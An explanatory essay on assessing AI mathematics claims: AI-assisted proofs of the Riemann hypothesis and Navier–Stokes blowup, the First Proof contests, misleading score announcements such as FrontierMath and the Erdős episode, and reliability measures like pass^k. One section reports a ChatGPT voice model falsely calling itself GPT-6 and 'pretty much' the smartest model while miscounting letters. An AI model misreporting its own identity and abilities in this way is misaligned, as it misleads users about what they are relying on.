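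Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in a shorter post on Mastodon. The mathematician starts with a slowly varying flow and adds a small, localised, rapidly varying ripple. The slow flow makes the ripple grow exponentially but is hardly affected by it. Just before the blowup, the ripple becomes the slow flow for a still finer ripple, and the process repeats. In earlier work on similar equations, the outside force was not perfectly smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster achieved a smooth force for several equations, including Euler in three dimensions, with what Tao calls "significant AI input". Tao adds that events forced them to release the work much earlier than planned.

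Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports both sides. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex privately for their research, and Buckmaster asked whether those sessions had informed OpenAI's result. OpenAI replies that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

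Even if the denial is accurate, the question of credit remains open, because people can learn that an approach is promising without seeing a manuscript. In a search with thousands of agents, knowing which approach an expert is pursuing could save a lot of work. But the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was already in print, so a model could have started from the published work without any tip. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the best evidence would be OpenAI's own records.

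Even if Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's system still had a lot to do. The results he and Alpöge released in September covered the Euler equations but not Navier–Stokes, where friction tends to smooth out the fine ripples that the method needs. If the system borrowed the method, its grade would drop from autonomous to collaborative, with people outside the company as the collaborators, but the proof still wouldn't be a human one.

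OpenAI also published a written proof. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem stands because Lean accepted a proof of it, but readers can't assume that Lean has checked the written explanation of why it is true.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. Both proofs have Lean versions. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, credits heavy use of AI for both results but notes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes experts expected to work. Specialists therefore had the general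 plan, and the hard part was carrying it out. In this approach, a computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, and rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution lies nearby.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, we could predict how many primes there are up to n. Under the hypothesis, the actual number differs from this prediction by at most about √n times a slowly growing factor. For n = 1,000,000, the prediction is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. The difference is about 130, while √n is 1,000.

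*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

His main example concerns a technique the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov counts points by building a function that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a triple zero at every point, there are at most four points. Repeated zeros involve derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a derivative.

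Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would use a thousand lifts. Alpöge says Claude had tens of ideas as surprising as this one.

The timeline in his letter starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Some of the groundwork may therefore have come from another company's AI.

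Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objects to claims that AI solved the problem alone. He points to months of guidance by Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, and concludes that current AI could not have done it without him. Marcus is right that AI did not work alone, and Quanta Magazine agrees that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide. But nobody has published an attempt by the same model without Alpöge, so the evidence doesn't show that his help was indispensable.

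Alpöge is also the only witness to the collaboration. He works for Anthropic, which gains from praise of Claude, while he gains from any credit for himself. These interests could bias his account in opposite directions, but even without bias he may not remember a long collaboration exactly. The saved conversations would be better evidence.

Checking the proof took some organised effort but little mathematical insight. Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. According to Torres, the Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in the community's library. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an independent check of all 175,187 files, which Rubinstein ran with Claude Code. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, separately written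 checking program also found no errors.

Almost all of the proof has yet to be explained. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the simplest case with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. The Lean code proves those statements, but no one can yet read it as an argument.

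### Spanning trees and class groups

If a company knows the price of every possible cable link between a group of towns, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins them all. Khanna, Putterman and Song's method finds this tree without making random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible links. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for decades.

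Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. Academics normally benefit from claiming ideas, so their statement that they contributed few is good evidence. It is less informative about selection, such as how many attempts failed or how many other problems they tried first.

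The division of labour also shows why "essentially autonomous" can be misleading. If the AI supplied the ideas and people checked them, then people turned a plausible argument into one that others could rely on. In the Riemann proof, software did most of the checking.

Much less is public about DeepMind's result on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture is about number systems in which a number can have more than one factorisation. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but if numbers of the form a + b√−5 are allowed, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorisation, and the conjecture predicts how often each possible class group occurs.

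According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026), Pagano guided a team of agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4, and a computer checked the main theorems. Pagano is a number theorist at Concordia University, so his guidance could have included the key idea, or it could have been a choice of which case to try. The computer check doesn't show which, because it only tests whether the theorems are true.

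### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

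This is strong evidence that people didn't steer the model heavily. Even one hour of expert attention per problem would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's report that most of the successful results also came from a single prompt, which suggests that people didn't concentrate their help on the problems that worked out. A person can supply a method in a single prompt but can't react to what the model does next.

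People still chose the 4,000 problems and decided which results to publish. One prompt can also start a great deal of computing, so the figure measures human help but not how many agents ran or how long they searched.

The same numbers give a success rate:

```
372 / 4,000 = 9.3%
```

Some of the 372 were progress rather than full solutions, so the rate of full solutions was lower. The rate also depends on what is counted. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 significant results, which is closer to the number of manuscripts than to the number of problems. Dividing 706 by 4,000 would nearly double the apparent rate.

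A rate of 9% is very high for open research problems. Few mathematicians could settle or advance one in eleven of the questions on a long list outside their own speciality. But the record also suggests that the model would usually fail on a new open problem, which a reader who sees only the figure of 372 might not realise. The rate would be lower for a list of harder problems.

When most attempts fail, the checks that pick out the successes must be very reliable. About 3,630 problems had no result worth posting. If OpenAI's checks had let through wrong answers to 5% of those, it would have released about 180 false results. Three results were withdrawn, which suggests that the checks were far better than that, though mistakes may still turn up. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) puts the share of papers with Lean code at about 45%. Torres notes that nobody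 had yet run the strictest tests on many of these. Aaronson observed in November that several AI results had needed retraction, but none with a Lean proof.

The manuscripts were weaker on explanation. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least say which steps are new and which are well known. She complains that OpenAI left out proper credit for ideas and spread 372 results over 719 files, the number left after the withdrawals. She objects that OpenAI left other people to do work that authors normally do, but she doesn't dispute that the results are useful or largely true.

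### First Proof

OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems. In First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, the organisers choose. They collect research questions that mathematicians have already answered but not yet published, which makes it unlikely that a model has seen the solutions. There have been three rounds of ten problems each:

| Round | Who took part | Problems solved, out of 10 |
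|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (pilot) | Companies' internal systems and public models | DeepMind's Aletheia: 6 |
| June 2026 | Public models only: one from OpenAI and three from academic groups | IMProofBench: 6 or 7; ChatGPT-5.5 Pro: 4 or 5 |
| October 2026 | Five systems | ProofCouncil: 9; GPT-6 Astra: 7 |

The pilot put few limits on how companies worked. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models and were too opaque for outsiders to inspect. That makes it hard to say how much of the pilot's success came from the models and how much from the people running them.

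For June the organisers tightened the protocol and accepted only publicly available models. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part. A public model is easier to judge because other people can ask it the same question. The rule also kept out the companies' strongest systems, so the June scores probably understate what AI could do at the time.

The organisers paid experts to mark the proofs and brought them together for two days at Harvard. A proof passed if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, much as a journal accepts a paper with small revisions. Some answers were borderline, which explains scores such as "6 or 7".

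Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, called grading the AI's answers "kind of a painful, thankless task". Howlett describes large amounts of worthless text around the good ideas. The AI's strengths were persistence and knowledge of obscure papers. In one case it carried out a strategy that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

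The June round also gave some evidence of how much a scaffold adds to the model it uses. IMProofBench, built at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, uses the same ChatGPT model as OpenAI's entry but lets it consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it gets stuck. It solved about two more problems than OpenAI's entry. The round had only ten problems, so the difference could be luck, but it is consistent with the larger gains from scaffolds in olympiad tests.

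Radar Digital's *Harvard debates mathematical proofs produced by AI* (2026) reports the October results, in which the five systems together solved all ten problems. Thirty specialists judged the answers for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

The choice of problems probably explains much of the gap between seven out of ten on First Proof and the 9% success rate of OpenAI's October release, though the models also differed. Mathematicians had already solved every First Proof problem, so each one was within reach of existing methods and small enough for a research paper. OpenAI's list consisted of open problems, some of which may be out of anyone's reach. Choosing a problem that is known to have a manageable solution is therefore a human contribution to the result.

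### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Most mathematicians want a proof to show why a theorem is true. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) object on these grounds, arguing that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share it. A proof is especially valuable because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Readers can check each step on their own, which no one can do with 17 million lines of code.

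De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs are a widely recognised standard of certainty, but they argue that certainty was never the only purpose of a proof. On the usual view, an ordinary proof convinces because someone could in principle turn it into a formal one. Now that AI produces formal proofs in bulk, De Toffoli and Duede expect mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof.

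Rubinstein's published scripts weaken the point about trust, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks instead of trusting Alpöge. But rerunning them shows only that the theorem is true, which De Toffoli and Duede find inadequate.

Tao (2026) had raised a related worry on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. He argued that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would make little direct difference to practical work such as weather forecasting, because engineers already know well what their simulations can and can't do. In his view, the problem was valuable mainly because the search for a solution might produce new mathematics, and an AI-generated answer that taught people little could end that search without producing any.

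One could reply that the concern for understanding is about the aims of mathematics, not what AI systems can do. If the question is whether an AI system can settle a famous problem, a correct proof counts even if nobody understands it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who shares the concern for understanding, writes that knowing a statement is true has value of its own, "sometimes enormous". He would welcome an AI's answer to a question that had bothered him for years, but wouldn't consider the work finished until he understood it.

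The reply rebuts any suggestion that the Riemann proof doesn't really show mathematical ability, but it doesn't cover explaining, which is also an ability that people can test. Idrissi finds that models spend paragraphs on elementary details and give the key point only a passing phrase. First Proof's graders similarly found that models were better at solving problems than at crediting the earlier work behind the solutions. On this evidence, the systems of late 2026 are much better at finding proofs than at explaining them, and people still do most of the work of making correct results usable by other mathematicians.

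## How demonstrations and announcements mislead

Most people learn about AI mathematics from launch posts, livestreams and short clips rather than from proofs or test logs. Such publicity can be accurate and still mislead people about what a system can do. Sometimes an organisation knowingly withholds a fact that would change people's judgement (concealment). More often, the announcement leaves the fact out or puts it far from the headline (omission), or includes it but the audience overlooks it (audience error). Careful readers can avoid audience errors but cannot account for unpublished conditions.

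### Three scores on one exam

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) begins by ranking o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, the high-school contest with the problem about triples. Further down, it gives several scores on the 2024 contest:

| Model | How it reached its answers | Score out of 15 |
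|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | One attempt | 6.7 |
| o1-preview | Vote of 64 attempts | 8.5 |
| o1 | One attempt | 11.1 |
| o1 | Vote of 64 attempts | 12.5 |
| o1 | Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a scoring program | 13.9 |

The top-500 ranking is based on the 13.9 in the last row. To get that score, o1 wrote 1,000 solutions to each problem, and a program trained to rate solutions picked the answers. Students submit one answer to each problem. OpenAI gives no ranking for 11.1, o1's score on single attempts, so readers can't tell whether that score would have made the top 500.

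The model ChatGPT users could try that day was o1-preview, an early version. On a single attempt, it solved fewer than half as many problems as the headline result implied.

OpenAI disclosed all these figures on the same page, but the opening sentence, which people were most likely to repeat, left out the 1,000 attempts. OpenAI reported its results on a programming contest better. It first said that a specially trained version of o1 scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. It then added that the model scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal, when allowed 10,000 submissions.

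Companies still choose which score to show. A note in the results published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any setting for how long the model reasons. Every run involves some luck, so the best score of several tends to be slightly too high.

### Who had seen the questions

FrontierMath became a prominent test of AI mathematics soon after Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems, while no model then available had reached 2%.

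Until that day, the public didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding secret. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but 50, whose solutions Epoch AI planned to hold back. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement, asked for it before the November launch, and got it shortly before the o3 announcement.

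The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that the sponsor was an AI company, but many of them never heard this. When Epoch AI disclosed the funding, it didn't mention that OpenAI had access to the solutions. It disclosed that access in January 2025, after one of its contractors complained publicly.

Both organisations knew about the funding and the contract required them to keep it secret, so this was concealment. Epoch AI describes its later silence about access as a failure to clarify, which makes it an omission. The omission was serious because a score means much less if the company could have trained its model on the answers.

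None of this shows that OpenAI did so. In a reply to the complaint, quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI cited a verbal agreement that the company wouldn't use the problems for training, and argued that AI companies benefit from tests their models haven't seen. Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, quoted in Search Engine Journal, believed the 25% was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

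The held-back solutions later provided some evidence. A model that had trained on the answers should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

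The two differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* also found that five of the eight hardest problems solved by GPT-5 Pro were ones OpenAI hadn't seen. These tests aren't direct evidence about o3, but they show no sign that access to the solutions inflated the later scores.

### One model name, several scores

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and Epoch AI tested it. The model scored about 10%.

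The earlier claim was for o3 running with far more computing per problem than usual. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who said on the livestream that o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December results also included a lower bound. ARC Prize, the organisation behind another test called ARC-AGI, also ran the December version, and its *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes that version as using nearly the maximum resources. By April the model had changed, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the test had changed too.

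OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5 in August 2025 gave o3 a third score, 15.8%. All three scores may be accurate for the version, settings and problems used. People who expected 25% from the public model misread the announcement, but understandably, because few viewers would have realised that "aggressive test-time compute" described a system they might never be able to use.

### How much of the 94% is progress

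Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the test.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' ranking hardly changed but that scores rose across the board. Models had been losing marks for correct work because the answer key contained errors.

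A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that no model ever got credit for a flawed problem, and that the flawed problems were as hard as the others. Dividing an old score by 0.58 then gives the score on the sound problems:

```
o3, April 2025:             10% / 0.58 = 17%
best model, end of 2025:    40% / 0.58 = 69%
best model, September 2026:              94%
```

These assumptions are deliberately extreme, since models probably got some credit on flawed problems. Even so, the improvement since o3 is very large. But the faulty answer key had made the published scores understate what AI could do, so the real gain during 2026 could have been as small as 25 percentage points instead of 54.

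The 94% also measures more than the network alone, because Epoch AI lets each model run Python and use up to a million tokens per problem. The model submits an answer that a program can check, so a high score doesn't show that the model could have proved its answers correct.

### What "found solutions" meant

Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. He added that it had made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

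Finding a solution can mean working it out or looking it up, and GPT-5 had found its solutions in existing papers. The Decoder reports that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Futurism's *Do the Math* reports, and Weil deleted it.

The problems were correctly described as "listed as open", but they were not "previously unsolved". Weil, an executive, seems to have misread Sellke's post and then repeated the error to a much larger audience. There is no sign of concealment, and anyone could check the claim against Bloom's site.

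Some of the criticism went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and presented them as its own. But Weil's post, not the model, presented the results of a literature search as discoveries. The search was still valuable, because it found papers that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed. An old paper may use different terms and never mention Erdős, so recognising that it settles one of his problems can take mathematical skill. Finding such a paper could save a mathematician months of work on a problem that someone had already solved. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that Terence Tao and other mathematicians saw the usefulness of AI as the lesson of the episode.

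The same skill can raise a test score. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The person who wrote the problem hadn't known about the preprint.

Others concluded from the Erdős episode that language models couldn't solve such problems on their own. Mein-MMO's *AI seemed to have found "solutions for ten previously unsolved problems* described this as beyond their abilities at the time, but newer models soon managed it. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reports that in January 2026 a user named Somani pasted a problem into ChatGPT and had a full solution 15 minutes later. ChatGPT had found a 2013 post by the mathematician Noam Elkies about a similar problem, but its own proof differed in important ways. Somani then formalised the proof with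 software, and it checked out. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which no existing paper had settled.

### A week-long sprint with expert feedback

First Proof's February 2026 pilot gave AI systems a week to prove ten unpublished results. According to Scientific American, the rules banned mathematical input from people. When the week ended, OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten problems, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had "a high chance of being correct". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company later lowered this to at least five, after experts found that one of the proofs it had been confident about was wrong.

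OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts had read some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts.

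These kinds of help could matter more than OpenAI's phrase "limited human supervision" suggests. Asking for a clearer explanation of a step may only improve the wording, but it can also show the model where its argument has a gap, much as "check the fourth line" would point it to an error in a multiplication. Choosing among several attempts can also have a large effect. If a model proved a theorem on 30% of its attempts, and an expert could always recognise a correct proof, the expert would find one among four attempts 76% of the time.

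OpenAI itself described the process, including the help, and The Sociable quotes Pachocki's admission that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". But "some attempts" and "some problems" are too vague for a reader to know which proofs the model produced unaided. Lauren Williams of First Proof asked how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved.

The sprint left it unclear why the companies' internal systems did better than public models. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI together solved eight of the ten problems, at least partially. The best public models had solved two in the organisers' tests, and outside groups who built scaffolds around public models added only one more. The article suggests three possible reasons for the gap: better unreleased models,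 better scaffolds, or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

The June round removed much of this doubt for the systems that took part. The organisers ran every query themselves, and according to Harvard FAS, the people running them didn't know which system they were using. Under those conditions, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of ten new problems, about as many as OpenAI's internal model had probably solved in February with staff help. The problems were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that four months later a public model could do comparable work without that help. OpenAI had also moved to a simple prompting strategy that generates proofs automatically, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

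### The voice that called itself GPT-6

A failure can mislead as easily as a success. In a widely shared clip posted on 13 September 2026, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It said three, when the answer is four, and gave the same answer after spelling the word out correctly. It also said that its underlying model was GPT-6 and that this was "pretty much" the smartest model available.

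*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee replied that the answer came from GPT-Live-1, an older model used in voice mode, and not from GPT-6. GPT-Live-1 can pass hard questions to a stronger model, but it didn't in the clip. Husk asked why it wouldn't do so when a user tells it to check its answer, and the employee called that a "good point".

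A model's claim about which model it is deserves no more trust than its claim that it ran Python, so the clip is no evidence about GPT-6. It is good evidence about ChatGPT Voice as a product, because the stronger model was available and the system failed to use it. The wrong letter count was not a one-off. *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the same test in July, on the day GPT-Live-1 came out, when the answer given was two.

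The misunderstanding was partly OpenAI's fault. People who talk to ChatGPT can't easily tell which model is replying, and the voice gave them the wrong name. Viewers who judged the company's best model by the clip were also wrong, because one product's mistakes don't show what every model can do. Landymore explains the mix-up but still concludes that chatbots are "as prone as ever" to such mistakes. The clip can't support that conclusion, which would require putting the same questions to older and newer systems.

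Viral clips are also a selected sample. If a system gets 1% of simple questions wrong, someone who asks it a hundred of them has a 63% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and can post just that one. Posting only the mistake misleads in the opposite direction from showing only the best of 1,000 attempts.

### Old failures and cautious forecasts

People often keep citing failures after newer models have overcome them. In 2026, for example, people were still citing Apple's 2024 paper on the kiwi problem. Such a citation can describe the paper accurately and still be wrong about current models. It usually leaves out the date or the name of the model.

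Forecasts suggest that this kind of error has been common. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have done well by taking what those leaders expected within six months and allowing six to eighteen months for it.

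Some of the largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

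In August 2025, Todd predicted that the top score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026. He compares this with the 94% that models reached on the corrected test, but part of that gap comes from the corrections. Models had already reached 40% on the uncorrected test by the end of 2025, so his forecast was too low on either version.

While some forecasts were too cautious, others were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Some apparent misses are hard to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its writer first decided that the prediction had failed within months, then found on closer inspection that the case was less clear.

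Todd gives one reason why low scores mislead people. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, but AI progress was following a curve on which it was as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Four doublings would take a score of 2% to 32%, even though a model that fails 98 questions out of 100 looks hopeless.

### What human help can hide

Sceptics often argue that human help makes AI look better at mathematics than it is, and they are right about some results. In the February sprint, people chose attempts and passed on expert feedback, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much this helped. Huang and Yang's first olympiad solutions included hints about which method to use. Alpöge also guided Claude in the work that led to the Riemann proof.

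This claim does not hold in general for the systems of late 2026. OpenAI's October release contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, which left people little room to supply the mathematics. In the June round of First Proof, mathematicians with no stake in the models' success ran the tests. The dispute over who supplied the method for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't affect either result.

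The AI may also be the one giving the help. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. So in most of the papers that mentioned AI, people reported doing the main work themselves.

Human help can hide a model's failures more easily than its lack of ability. For example, the papers from OpenAI's October release leave out the model's attempts at roughly nine in ten of the problems it received.

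## How to test reliability and separate the sources of success

Anyone who relies on an AI system's answers needs to know how often it fails, which a list of its successes can't show. Testers can measure the failure rate by asking the system the same questions several times and counting every failure.

### Right once or right every time

Some testers use pass^k, the share of problems a model solves on all k attempts. It is stricter than pass@1 (one attempt) or pass@k (at least one success in k attempts). *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents that handle customer-service requests, introduced pass^k for work in which one good result out of several isn't enough.

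Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right on every attempt at every problem, whatever happened on the others. Its scores over four attempts are then:

```
pass@1 = 0.97              = 97%
pass@4 = 1 − 0.03^4        = 99.9999%
pass^4 = 0.97^4            = 89%
```

The model is almost perfect by one measure but fails on more than one problem in ten by another. *Claw-Eval* (2026) treats pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds on performance. A large gap between them means the model can do a task sometimes but not consistently.

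Testers often run more than k attempts and estimate pass^k from all of them. If a model is right on c attempts out of n, the formula in *τ-bench* gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no failure:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from six, and if one of the six was wrong, only five of those choices exclude it. The problem's pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 33%, although the model got it right five times out of six.

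### Why attempts aren't independent

The 89% figure assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but in practice the chance varies between tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of *τ-bench*'s shopping tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, the second figure would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must have completed some tasks on nearly every attempt and failed others on nearly every attempt.

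Two models with the same average can therefore differ a great deal in use. Imagine a hundred questions. Model A has a 97% chance on each of them, while Model B always gets the same 97 right and the same three wrong:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | almost 100% | 89% |
| Model B | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Retrying or voting would remove nearly all of Model A's errors and none of Model B's. But a user could learn which questions Model B gets wrong and avoid them. If every attempt starts fresh, differences in difficulty between questions can only raise pass^4 above the 89% that the simple formula gives.

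Consistency alone isn't worth much, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The paper combines this score with measures of robustness (such as whether an agent handles "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" equally well) and of whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

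Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, so newer models can fail less often than older ones without scoring as more reliable. For example, a model that goes from always failing a task to always completing it gains nothing in outcome consistency. For a user who wants correct answers, pass^k is the more useful measure.

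Repeating a question can also fail to expose unreliability. If the software always picks the most probable token, every attempt gives much the same answer, and a model that happens to get one wording right will score a perfect pass^k on it. Testers can guard against this by changing the question slightly between attempts.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test on 24 November 2026 that combines repeated attempts with slight changes to the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 easy questions, arranged in 136 families of four. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

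*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam that groups questions into families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models could not search the web or run code, so any success came from the network and any reasoning it wrote.

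Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on single attempts, and all five scored 100% when one correct answer in four attempts was enough. They passed an average of 85.8% of question families when every attempt at every variant in a family had to be correct. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% of families, so it failed about ten of the 136 families. Faisal reports 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

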